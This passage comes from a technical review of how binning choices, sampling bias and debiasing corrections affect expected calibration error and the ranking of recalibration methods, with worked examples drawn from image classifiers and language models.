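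The treatment of empty bins also affects the plain average. Kirscher and colleagues average over non-empty bins only, whereas Huang and colleagues' formula divides by the total number of bins. If five of fifteen bins hold data and the empty ones count as zero, the second rule gives a third of the first rule's result. Someone trying to compute ECE can accidentally compute the plain average by averaging the gaps between the frequency and mean confidence that the scikit-learn function returns for each non-empty bin, because the function doesn't return the number of predictions in each bin.

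Weighting by data estimates the true calibration error as defined here, which is an average over cases. The plain average estimates the typical gap across the part of the probability scale that the classifier uses. It may suit someone who cares about rare predictions, and Nixon and colleagues argue that no single weighting suits every use. For a rare disease, the difference between a risk of 0.01 and one of 0.001 may matter far more than the difference between 0.300 and 0.301, so the ends of the scale deserve more weight. For recognizing unfamiliar inputs, they prefer good calibration in the middle of the scale, where a network's predictions should fall when it is uncertain.

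## Does the choice change which model or method looks best calibrated?

Researchers mostly use calibration error for comparisons, such as between two networks or between several ways of recalibrating one network. Changing the bins can change the ranking because it doesn't shift every score by the same amount. In practice, the ranking often changes when the candidates' scores are close and rarely when they are far apart.

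The easiest way to misrank models is to compare scores from different kinds of bins. In Dai and Wang's results, GPT-5.2 has a lower error than LLaMA-4-Maverick with both equal-width and equal-mass bins, but its equal-width score (0.082) is higher than LLaMA's equal-mass score (0.078). Cases where every candidate gets the same bins are harder.

### Older experiments in which the order changed

Nixon and colleagues took a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, recalibrated it in eight ways, and ranked the resulting versions by calibration error. They repeated the ranking with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and calculated the rank correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.37 with equal-width bins and 0.59 with equal-mass bins.

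The printed formula for rank correlation adds up the absolute differences between ranks, whereas Spearman's standard formula adds up their squares. With eight methods, the printed formula cannot give less than 0.62, even for two exactly opposite orders. The reported averages are lower than that, so they must come from a different formula, presumably the standard one. If so, a method typically moved by 2.6 places out of eight when the number of equal-width bins changed, and by 2.1 places with equal-mass bins. Two unrelated rankings would typically differ by 3.2 places.

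Measures that use only the top answer, such as ordinary ECE, were among the least stable. Their average correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.60 for measures that use the probabilities of all classes.

Switching from equal-width to equal-mass bins also changed the ranking, even though the predictions were the same. By ordinary ECE, temperature scaling fell from first to fifth of the eight methods, and isotonic regression rose from fifth to second.

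The eight versions probably had similar ECEs. In the same paper's tests of temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, average ECE was between 0.01 and 0.02. For a network that is right 95% of the time on 10,000 images, the noise floor is up to 0.007 with 15 bins and up to 0.012 with 50, so noise could easily determine how the versions rank.

Nixon and colleagues also trained ten networks of the same design on each of three datasets and compared their rankings under different measures. The average correlations between rankings were 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.11 to 0.35 on the easier MNIST. Networks of the same design probably have nearly the same true calibration error, especially on an easy task, so these rankings may be mostly noise. Pavlovic cites Ashukha and colleagues (2020), who also found that the ranking of models depended on the bins and cut-offs in measures with equal-mass bins.

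Roelofs and colleagues tested whether calibration scores can be used to choose the best recalibration method. For each of their ten networks, they compared temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin. They estimated which method was best from smooth curves fitted to the outputs. Choosing the method with the lowest 15-bin ECE agreed with that estimate for 3 of the 10 networks. Choosing by their own score, which sets the number of equal-mass bins from the data, agreed for 7.

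Choosing among the three methods at random would be right for 3.3 of the ten networks on average, so 15-bin ECE, which was right for three, did no better than guessing. The evidence for the alternative is weaker than 7 against 3 suggests. Only four networks had one score right and the other wrong. The alternative was right for all four, but four fair coin flips all land the same way one time in eight. The estimate of the best method also assumes that calibration curves always rise. The alternative makes the same assumption, which may have helped it.

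### Sampling bias depends on accuracy

Adding bins raises some models' ECE more than others', so the number of bins can change which models look better calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They applied temperature scaling to one family, the BiT ResNets, and plotted each model's ECE against the share of images it misclassified. The points lay close to a straight line, but the number of bins determined whether the line rose or fell, and so whether more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated.

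Minderer and colleagues explain this by the effect of accuracy on sampling bias. For the squared gap in a bin with n_b cases, the bias is

$$\frac{1}{n_b}\Big(\mathrm{Var}[A]+\mathrm{Var}[C]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,C]\Big)$$

where C is the confidence and A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a narrow bin the confidence hardly varies, so almost all of the bias comes from Var[A], which equals p(1 − p) at accuracy p. It falls from 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.5 to 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. In a wider bin the covariance matters too, and the bias is lower for a model whose confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. More accurate models tend to have the advantage on both counts.

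Adding bins therefore raises the scores of less accurate models more. The next table applies the folded normal formula to two made-up models, each tested on 10,000 cases with equal-mass bins. Each model's accuracy and overconfidence are constant across bins.

| Model | True calibration error | Average ECE, 15 bins | Average ECE, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
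| 90% accurate | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.029 |

With 15 bins, the less accurate model correctly has the lower measured calibration error, but with 100 bins the more accurate model does, even though its true calibration error is twice as large.

Minderer and colleagues' broader conclusions held when they repeated their main comparisons with different numbers and types of bins and with the L2 version of the error. Individual models changed rank, but the same ones tended to offer the best trade-offs between accuracy and calibration, meaning that no other model was better on both.

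Many of the models that swapped ranks also differed so much in accuracy that calibration would hardly matter in choosing between them. For example, one BiT model had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than another's but an ECE 0.009 higher. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can decline to use a low-confidence prediction, for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty whatever share of predictions the user declined, up to 70%.

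### Recent comparisons

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* scores the Laya model's confidences under five binning rules: 5, 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, and 10 equal-mass bins. Each score is the average ECE across four groups of questions, divided by type and number of options. Scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 for the published confidences, from 0.096 to 0.116 after isotonic regression, and from 0.065 to 0.091 after temperature scaling. Because these ranges do not overlap, temperature scaling looks best and the published confidences worst, even if each is scored under a different rule.

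Kirscher and colleagues computed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins for methods that label every point of an image, and found that the order of the methods was stable. The size of some differences helps to explain this. On brain scans, for example, recalibration reduced ECE from 0.34 to about 0.01 or less. Small sampling bias also helps to explain it, because each image supplies so many predictions. A street photograph in their Cityscapes dataset has about two million pixels, so the noise floor with 50 bins would be 0.002 or less if the pixels were independent. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so the real floor is higher, but it is still likely to be low compared with that of a test on a few hundred questions.

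Changing how the bins were weighted did change the ranking of methods on those brain scans. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. It reduced the ECE of one set of predictions from 0.340 to less than 0.001, which placed it among the best methods by that measure. But the average error with all bins weighted equally rose from 0.087 to 0.166, so by that measure the method was worse than no recalibration.

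*KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, shows a similar contrast. It ranks groups of patients instead of methods, and scores 1,248 combinations. The rankings from ten equal-width bins and ten equal-mass bins had a rank correlation of 0.96. The audit also ranks the attributes that divide patients into groups, and only four of these moved between the bottom and middle thirds. All four had errors between 0.040 and 0.042.

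Replacing the average gap with the largest gap in any bin changed the rankings much more, with a rank correlation of only 0.65 for the attributes. *KAISEN* treats the large maximum errors, which average 0.341, as a sign that the models are badly wrong somewhere. Some of this error may be noise, because the largest gap often comes from a bin with very few patients.

In a comparison of confidence signals, the ranking stayed the same but one of the differences nearly disappeared. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of estimating how likely a small Qwen2.5 language model is to be right: the confidence the model states, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it answers), and how often ten sampled answers agree. All three signals were available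 for 842 test questions.

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence looks better calibrated than the probe by 0.013 with 15 bins and by 0.001 with 10. About 28% of the answers were right, so a perfectly calibrated signal would have a noise floor of up to 0.048 with 15 bins and 0.039 with 10. Both signals score near or below those levels, so their scores are not good evidence that either is miscalibrated, let alone that one is worse.

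The distribution of the confidences may explain why the probe's score changes more. Stated confidence stays close to the overall rate of right answers, so it probably fills only a few bins, and extra bins add little noise. Each extra bin adds more noise when a signal's values are spread over the scale. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, gives the opposite order because it also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones.

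*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) compares predictors of different quality and finds that their order by the usual top-label error changes between 5 and 2,000 bins. Their order stays the same under the paper's own "truthful" errors, which a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting the true probabilities. This range of bins is extreme, since at 90% accuracy, 2,000 equally filled bins would need more than a million cases to bring the noise floor down to 0.01. The result shows that the order can depend on the number of bins, but not that it would change between 10 and 20.

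### A stable order can still be wrong

Different binning rules group the same predictions and outcomes, so chance variation in the test set affects the results under all of them. A method that does well on a test set by chance will tend to do well under every binning rule.

In the Laya results, for example, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* splits the data into five parts, fits the method on four and applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until it has held out each part once, so that it never scores a method on the items used to fit it. The scores for the five binning rules all come from one such split. The next table uses ten equal-width bins throughout and compares the scores from that split with the average over ten random splits, and with the scores when the same items are used for both fitting and scoring.

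| Method | Same items for fitting and scoring | One split | Average of ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 |

Temperature scaling beat isotonic regression under all five binning rules on a single split, but not on average over ten splits. Platt scaling ranked third on the single split and first on the ten-split average. Every method still improved on the published confidences, with a ten-split average far below their 0.143. The choice of split matters so much partly because one group of questions has only 25 items but counts for a quarter of the score.

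Sampling bias can also make two binning rules produce the same wrong ranking. If subgroups differ in size, equal-width and equal-mass bins both inflate the measured calibration error of the smallest ones. A high correlation like the 0.96 in *KAISEN* could therefore partly reflect group size.

### Methods fitted with the bins or data used to score them

The zeros in the table are an extreme case of an unfair comparison. Histogram binning sets each prediction to the frequency of right answers in its bin, so the prediction and the frequency agree by construction on the items used to fit it. Isotonic regression does the same for each of its steps. Both methods therefore score zero on those items with any bins that keep equal predictions together, so only testing on new data, not trying other bins, can reveal the problem.

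A method can score better when calibration is measured with the same bins used to fit it, even on new data, as happened in Nixon and colleagues' ImageNet experiment. One of the eight methods they compared on CIFAR-10 chooses the temperature that minimizes ECE. It ranked third by equal-width ECE and seventh by equal-mass ECE. Ordinary temperature scaling, which does not use bins, also fell four places, so matching bins may not fully explain the drop.

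Treating classes separately in the fitting or the score can matter just as much. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning both pooled across classes and fitted to each class separately, and scored each version with ordinary ECE and with ECE by class.

| Data and score | No recalibration | Pooled histogram binning | Histogram binning by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ECE | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
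| CIFAR-10, ECE by class | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ImageNet, ECE by class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Each form has the lower error on the score that matches it. On ImageNet, fitting by class appears to give a worse ordinary ECE than leaving the model unadjusted, but the best by-class score. The by-class scores on ImageNet may be mostly sampling bias, and the 0.002 difference on CIFAR-10 could be chance. The table is therefore better evidence that matching the method to the score affects which method looks best than that fitting by class is superior.

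Histogram binning has another advantage when the scoring bins are narrow, because it outputs only a few distinct values. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of the time on 1,000 test cases. Temperature scaling leaves every confidence too high by 0.01, and histogram binning outputs ten equally common values, each too high by 0.02. With ten equal-mass bins, the average measured error is about 0.025 for temperature scaling and 0.029 for histogram binning, which ranks them correctly. With 100 bins, the measured error for temperature scaling rises to 0.073. Histogram binning still fills only ten bins if ties stay together, so its measured error remains 0.029 and it looks much better calibrated.

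### A check for two published scores

A reader who has only two published scores can still check whether noise might explain the difference. The check needs the number of test cases n, the number of bins B and each model's accuracy a. For each model, calculate

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

This is the standard error of the accuracy. It is also an approximate upper limit on the standard error of binned ECE for any number of bins, because taking the absolute value of a noisy gap never makes it more variable. The noise floor is at most about 0.8 × √B × s, and sampling bias never exceeds it.

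Let D be the higher score minus the lower one, and let T = 2√(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the two models' values of s.

- If D is less than T, treat the scores as tied.
- If D is more than T plus the noise floor of the model with the higher score, noise is unlikely to explain the difference.
- If D is in between, compare the two noise floors. When the model with the higher score also has the higher floor, sampling bias may have produced the order. When it has the lower floor, the bias usually works against the observed order, which is then probably right.

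The table applies the check to four comparisons from these studies.

| Comparison | Test cases, bins | Scores | D | T | T plus floor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya on questions with 11 or more options, published and temperature-scaled | 270, 10 | 0.225 and 0.059 | 0.166 | 0.077 | 0.146 | Noise is an unlikely explanation |
| One BiT design after longer and shorter training | 40,000, 100 | 0.028 and 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.021 | In between |
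| Probe and stated confidence | 842, 15 | 0.050 and 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.092 | Tied |
| Laya on questions with 3 to 5 options, published and temperature-scaled | 681, 10 | 0.054 and 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.095 | Tied |

In the BiT comparison, the model with the higher score is also more accurate (82% against 77%). It has the lower noise floor, so the observed order is probably right.

The check is strict because it assumes the worst about both scatter and bias. It also treats the two scores as independent, although models tested on the same cases tend to share much of their sampling error. If the raw predictions are available, a paired bootstrap is better, because it scores both methods on the same resamples and records the difference each time. Kirscher and colleagues call a difference significant only if its 95% interval excludes zero. On aerial photographs of roads, this test distinguished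 two versions of a recalibration method whose ECEs differed by 0.0008 (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.0013). But a paired bootstrap does not remove sampling bias, so it can still favour the wrong method when the noise floors differ.

Neither approach detects errors that cancel within a bin. Nixon and colleagues' 450/550 classifier has a true calibration error of 0.465 but a ten-bin score of 0.003, so it would easily pass the check against a 90% accurate network that scored 0.10 on the same number of cases. Splitting each bin in half and scoring both models again would reveal the error in this particular case.

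## How many bins does a sample support, and can the remaining bias be corrected?

Adding bins reduces cancellation but increases noise, so for any sample some number of bins minimizes the combined error. Theory gives the rate at which this number should grow with sample size, but not its value for a particular sample.

### Balancing cancellation against noise

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) bounds both errors for binary classification. It assumes smoothness, as the earlier bound on hidden error does, but here L limits how fast the true frequency changes with confidence. The gap between true frequency and confidence can therefore change up to 1 + L times as fast as confidence.

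With B equal-width bins, cancellation can therefore hide at most (1 + L)/B. Futami and Fujisawa prove that the sampling error is on average at most √(2B ln 2 / n) for n cases. Adding the two limits gives

$$\text{average error of binned ECE}\ \le\ \frac{1+L}{B}+\sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}$$

The first term shrinks like 1/B and the second grows like √(B/n). Setting the derivative to zero gives the number of bins that minimizes the sum:

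$$B=\left(\frac{2(1+L)^2\,n}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of bins should therefore grow like n^(1/3), which makes the bound shrink like 1/n^(1/3). With eight times as many cases, the number of bins doubles and the bound halves. Equal-mass bins have the same growth rate but larger constants.

The formula is hard to use because L is unknown. If the true frequency is the same at every confidence, L is 0 and the best number of bins is about 1.4 × n^(1/3), or 14 bins for 1,000 cases. If the frequency rises at most as fast as confidence, L is 1 and the multiplier is 2.3, which gives 23 bins for the same sample. For Nixon and colleagues' 450/550 classifier, L is at least 17. At L = 17, the multiplier is nearly 10, which gives 97 bins.

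Every estimator of calibration error has to assume some smoothness. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* adapts a theorem that shows this for models whose outputs cover an interval around 0.5. For any estimator of squared calibration error and any sample size, there are populations on which the average estimate is off by essentially 0.125 or more, which is the square of a calibration error of about 0.35.

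Even when L is known, the bound is too loose to show how accurate a score is. For 10,000 cases and L = 1, the best choice of 49 bins gives a bound of 0.12. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 19 million cases. Real scores are usually much closer to the truth than the bound implies, partly because it adds the two errors, which push the score in opposite directions.

The cancellation term is also a worst case, since L1 errors cancel within a bin only if it contains both overconfident and underconfident predictions. If the calibration curve crosses the diagonal once and the predictions are well spread out, errors cancel in only one bin, and the amount missed shrinks like 1/B². Balancing that against the noise gives a number of bins that grows like n^(1/5), which is slower still.

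### Common rules for the number of bins

Some researchers use *Sturges' rule*, which comes from drawing histograms:

$$B=\lceil \log_2 n + 1\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The table compares the formula with n^(1/3), the square root of n, and the bound's minimum for L = 1.

| Cases (n) | Sturges' rule | n^(1/3) | Minimum of the bound, L = 1 | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 10 | 23 | 32 |
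| 10,000 | 15 | 22 | 49 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 17 | 37 | 83 | 224 |

Sturges' rule and n^(1/3) give about the same number of bins for 1,000 cases but diverge for larger samples. Sturges' rule adds only six bins between 1,000 and 50,000 cases, so nearly all the extra data reduce noise rather than improve resolution. That is overcautious for a large test set. With 50,000 cases and a confidence of 0.9, a calibrated classifier would have an average measured calibration error of about 0.004 with 17 equal-mass bins and 0.007 with 37, so doubling the resolution adds little bias.

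*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* applies Sturges' rule to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which gives 11 equal-mass bins. It compares three versions of the language model Qwen3-8B, and their order stayed the same with 15 and 32 bins. The stable order is only weak evidence about which version is better calibrated, because the three scores ranged only from 0.097 to 0.103 and the differences were not statistically significant.

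*A Ranking Approach* compares four rules for choosing the number of bins for a sample of size n: a fixed 10, n^(1/3), √n and n/20. On simulated data with a known error, 10 bins missed much of the error when the calibration curve oscillated. Using n/20 bins left a persistent bias, as it did on the Amazon reviews. The n^(1/3) and √n rules eventually came close to the true error, but they needed larger samples for more complicated curves.

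On the reviews, the results for the other rules depended on the model. Ten bins worked well for two of the four language models but not for the two trained on the SST-2 dataset. For those two, n^(1/3) bins still left a noticeable bias, while the scores with √n bins gradually approached the reference value. No fixed formula can therefore be best for every classifier, because the right number of bins depends on the shape of the calibration curve, which is unknown in advance.

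### How many bins can a test use?

Someone who only wants to know whether a model is miscalibrated can sometimes use far more bins than someone who wants to estimate the error. Kipnis calculated the limit in July 2026 for forecasts of continuous quantities, with the percentiles divided into N equal bins. Let ε be the total difference between the bins' true shares of outcomes and the equal shares that calibrated forecasts would give. When the signal is small, the strength of the evidence for miscalibration is roughly

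$$u\approx\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{2N}}$$

For the best possible test, the false-alarm rate and the worst-case miss rate add up to about 2Φ(−u/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The sum is 32% when u = 2 and 5% when u = 4. Quadrupling the number of bins halves u, unless the finer bins reveal more miscalibration.

Solving for N gives the largest number of bins that keeps the sum of the two error rates below a target R:

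$$N_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{n^2\varepsilon^4}{8\,[\Phi^{-1}(1-R/2)]^2}\right\rfloor$$

Kipnis applies this to the smooth wave with 50 cycles and a total error of 0.127. With 5,000 outcomes and a target of 10%, the limit is 303 bins. With four times as many bins, the error rates would add up to about 41%.

With too few bins, the wave's positive and negative errors cancel within each bin. The n^(1/3) rule would give 17 bins, which would reduce the wave's measured error from 0.127 to about 0.0025. Even with 100 bins the measured error would be zero, because each bin would run exactly from a crest to a trough or back. A test for this wave needs more than 100 bins but not many more than 300.

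The limit depends on the fourth power of ε, so it falls quickly as the error gets smaller. With the same 5,000 outcomes and target, an error of 0.05 allows only about 7 bins, and an error of 0.03 allows fewer than one. These small numbers are rough because the formula assumes many bins. The user must also decide what size of error is worth detecting before applying the formula.

The ε in this formula is not a classifier's ECE, so the 303 does not apply to classifiers. The √N in the denominator has a counterpart in the debiased estimator for classifiers described below.

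### The sweep method

Roelofs and colleagues let the data determine the number of bins. Their *sweep* method uses the monotonicity assumption, so it treats any fall in the observed frequencies as a sign that the bins are too small. It works as follows:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence and divide them into two equal-mass bins.
2. Compute the observed frequency in each bin.
3. If no bin has a lower frequency than the bin below it, repeat with one more bin.
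4. At the first fall, stop and go back to the last number of bins that passed.
5. Compute binned ECE with that number.

If the frequencies never fall, the sweep continues until each prediction has its own bin. The table shows the method applied to the twenty made-up scans.

| Equal-mass bins | Observed frequencies, from lowest confidence to highest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20, 0.80 | Pass |
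| 3 | 0.17, 0.43, 0.86 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60, 1.00 | Pass |
| 5 | 0.25, 0.00, 0.75, 0.50, 1.00 | Fail |

The sweep stops at four bins, where the binned ECE is 0.118 in the L1 version (0.206 with five bins) and 0.134 in the L2 version.

The sweep also detects the 450/550 classifier's error, which ten equal-width bins hide. All the wrong answers have the lower confidence, so the frequency of correct answers never falls as confidence rises, and the sweep ends with one prediction per bin. The L1 score is then 0.465, the true error.

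The sweep fails when the true calibration curve falls as well as rises. It treats a real fall as noise and stops early, leaving wide bins in which errors can cancel. In the construction by Kumar and colleagues, where the true frequency alternates between 1 and 0, the sweep would stop at two bins or fewer and report an error close to zero instead of 0.49 or more.

Accuracy is more likely to fall as confidence rises when the conditions behind the monotonicity argument do not hold. Roelofs and colleagues mention that this could happen with training objectives other than likelihood, or with test data from a different source than the training data. If a model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of image, its true accuracy could be lower at a confidence of 0.95 than at 0.85. The argument also does not obviously cover the confidence that a language model states in words, since that number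 is not a probability fitted to outcomes in the same way.

Even when the assumption holds, the sweep can choose too many bins for a well-calibrated model. Roelofs and colleagues found that four or fewer bins were best for a perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread confidences, but the sweep chose poorly in that case. It came close to the best number for a miscalibrated classifier. The sweep also chooses different numbers of bins for different models, so two scores in the same table may have different noise floors.

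### Subtracting the sampling bias

Another approach is to keep the bins but subtract an estimate of the bias. This is easiest for squared error, where the bias in each bin is simply the variance of the observed frequency. Bröcker, and Ferro and Fricker, proposed such a correction for weather forecasts in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues later analysed it for classifiers. The *debiased estimator* of squared calibration error is

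$$\hat{E}^2=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\text{conf}_b-\text{freq}_b)^2-\frac{\text{freq}_b\,(1-\text{freq}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.90, and 85 of them are correct. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05² = 0.0025. The estimated variance of the observed accuracy is 0.85 × 0.15 / 99 = 0.0013, and subtracting it leaves about 0.0012. Taking the square root gives a corrected gap of about 0.035, down from 0.05. The divisor is 99 instead of 100 because the accuracy is estimated from the same predictions, which makes their scatter look slightly too small.

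Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, use a form of the estimator that makes the source of the bias easier to see. It uses the difference between each case's outcome and its confidence. The square of the average difference in a bin equals the average product of the differences over all pairs of cases, including each case paired with itself. These self-pairs cause the upward bias because their products are never negative. Sun and colleagues therefore average only over pairs of different cases and skip bins with a single case.

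If all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, this gives the same result as the formula above. If the confidences vary, it also corrects for their variation.

### How much data the correction saves

Kumar and colleagues prove that the debiased estimator needs fewer cases than the uncorrected one to estimate the true squared error E² to within 50%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed is proportional to √B/E² for the debiased estimator and B/E² for the uncorrected one. With 100 bins, the debiased estimator therefore needs about a tenth as many cases, apart from constants.

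The reason is that the bias has the same sign in every bin, but what remains after the correction does not. Consider a perfectly calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.9, tested on 10,000 cases in 100 equal-mass bins. Without the correction, each bin adds 0.09/10,000 on average to the squared error, for a total of 0.0009. That looks like a calibration error of 0.03. After the correction, the bins' contributions are positive in some bins and negative in others, and they mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about

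$$\frac{p(1-p)\sqrt{2B}}{n}=\frac{0.09\times\sqrt{200}}{10{,}000}\approx 0.00013$$

This is the counterpart of the √(2N) in Kipnis's formula. Extra bins still make small errors harder to detect, but the cost grows like √B instead of B. With 1,000 cases and an accuracy of 0.9, a test based on the debiased estimator could reliably detect a uniform error of about 0.05 with 15 bins and about 0.07 with 100. ("Reliably" here means 5% false alarms and 5% misses.)

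The saving applies to rough estimates like these. For a fixed classifier and fixed bins, the error of both estimators shrinks at a rate of 1/√n once the sample is large enough for high precision.

Kumar and colleagues checked the result using a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10. They used 3,000 images to recalibrate the network and group its outputs, then drew samples of various sizes from the other 7,000 and compared each estimate with the value computed from all 7,000. Over 1,000 draws, the debiased estimates were much closer to that value, especially with small samples or 100 bins per class. With 10 bins, the two estimators usually performed similarly, but the debiased one avoided very bad estimates.

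Correcting the sampling bias can also change which model someone chooses. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Kumar and colleagues wanted a recalibrated model with a calibration error below 1.5%. Using the uncorrected estimates of that error, they could allow only 15 distinct output values per class, compared with 100 using the debiased estimates. The model with 15 values had a 13% higher mean squared error.

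Noise adds less error after the correction, so the best number of bins is larger. Sun and colleagues show that, for squared top-label error, this number grows like n^(2/5) if the calibration curve is as smooth as Futami and Fujisawa assume. The constant is again unknown, but setting it to 1 gives 16, 40 and 76 bins for 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 cases.

### Negative estimates

The debiased estimate of squared error can be negative, although the true value cannot. If 89 of the 100 predictions at 0.90 are correct, subtracting the estimated variance of 0.0010 from the squared gap of 0.0001 gives −0.0009. The estimate is negative because the observed frequency is closer to the confidence than it would typically be even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated.

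For a perfectly calibrated classifier, an unbiased estimator of squared calibration error must average zero, so some negative estimates are expected. Replacing them with zero brings back part of the upward bias, which matters when someone averages scores over several datasets or subgroups. It is better to average the estimates of squared error, including the negative ones, and take the square root at the end.

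### Correcting the L1 version

The usual L1 score has no equally simple correction, because the bias of an absolute value depends on the true gap. Kumar and colleagues propose estimating the bias by simulation. For each bin, they draw new frequencies from a normal distribution centred on the observed frequency, with the variance implied by the number of cases in the bin. They then take the average simulated score minus the original score as the bias, and subtract it from the original score.

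For the bin with a confidence of 0.90 and a frequency of 0.85, the average simulated gap is 0.0526, so the correction reduces the gap from 0.05 to 0.047. Kumar and colleagues found that the correction brought ECE estimates closer to the reference values on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they call it a heuristic and prove no guarantees for it.

The correction works least well for a perfectly calibrated classifier. The simulation starts from the observed gaps, which are already due to chance, and adds the same amount of noise again. This doubles the variance of the gaps, so the average simulated score is √2 times the average original score, and the correction removes only about 41% of the bias. With 1,000 cases, 15 equal-mass bins and a confidence of 0.9, it would reduce the average score from 0.029 to 0.017 instead of to zero.

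### What no correction of this kind can recover

Debiasing removes the effect of noise on the gap in each bin, but it doesn't correct for errors that cancel inside the bin and make the gap too small. With ten equal-width bins, the 450/550 classifier has a squared gap of 0.000009 and a debiased squared error of about −0.0002, although its true L2 calibration error is 0.47.

The debiased estimate is therefore too low on average whenever wide bins hide error. The uncorrected score can even be closer to the truth if its sampling bias happens to offset the hidden error. This offset is accidental and changes with the sample size, so it is not a reason to leave the bias in.

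In simulations where the true calibration error was known, Roelofs and colleagues found that both the sweep and the debiased estimator were better than ordinary binned ECE when all three used equal-mass bins. For artificial classifiers modelled on real networks, the average absolute bias was 0.35 for the sweep and 0.50 for the debiased estimator with 15 bins, presumably in percentage points. For perfectly calibrated classifiers, the debiased estimator was better than the sweep. The sweep assumes that the calibration curve never falls, and this was true of all the simulated curves, so the results for the classifiers modelled on real networks may favor it.

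### Confidence intervals near zero

A corrected score still varies from sample to sample, so it needs a confidence interval. The common choice is a *percentile bootstrap* interval, which spans, say, the middle 95% of the scores from bootstrap resamples.

This goes wrong for ordinary binned ECE when the true error is small, because resampling adds a second round of noise, as the L1 simulation does. For the calibrated classifier with an average ECE of 0.029, the average resampled ECE would be about 0.041, even further from the true value of zero.

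The intervals in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* are consistent with this upward shift. For the original Qwen3-8B model, ECE is 0.097 and the 95% interval runs from 0.075 to 0.126, extending 0.022 below the score and 0.029 above it. The intervals for the two fine-tuned versions also extend further above the score than below it. With 1,000 questions, 11 bins and the original model's accuracy of 56%, the noise floor is at most 0.042. The original model's ECE is above that, so the model is very probably miscalibrated, but the interval's limits are likely to be somewhat too high.

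Debiasing the score first does not fully solve the problem. As Sun and colleagues explain, the debiased squared error behaves differently when the true error is exactly zero. For a miscalibrated model, its random variation shrinks like 1/√n. For a calibrated one it shrinks faster, roughly like √B/n, so a method suited to one case can give the wrong interval in the other. They build an interval that allows for both:

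1. Compute the debiased squared error, and replace it with zero if it is negative.
2. Estimate its standard error as for a miscalibrated model, and form an interval that does not extend below zero.
3. Include zero if a perfectly calibrated model could plausibly have produced an estimate this large.
4. Take the square roots of the two ends, to get an interval for calibration error itself.

In the third step, a 90% interval includes zero when the estimated calibration error is below a cut-off. For a classifier with many classes, tested on 1,000 cases with bins 0.05 wide, the cut-off is about 0.04. With 10,000 cases, it is about 0.012.

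Sun and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated samples per setting, each with only 100 cases. Their 90% intervals contained the true error about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the error was small. Two other general-purpose methods were valid but gave wider intervals.

The guarantee holds for large samples if the calibration curve is smooth, the confidences cover the whole possible range, and every bin has enough cases. For top-label calibration with the smoothness assumed above, the number of bins must grow faster than n^(1/4), so that cancellation becomes negligible, but more slowly than n. A small test set may not meet these conditions if the network is confident and leaves the lower bins nearly empty.

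On two older networks trained on CIFAR-100, the intervals were narrow enough to separate some methods but not others. For a DenseNet, the estimated calibration error was 5.2% after temperature scaling (90% interval 4.3% to 6.0%). Training with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, gave 7.7% (6.8% to 8.4%), an interval that does not overlap the first. For a ResNet, the error was 5.8% after temperature scaling and 5.5% after training with a penalty for miscalibration, and the intervals overlapped almost completely.

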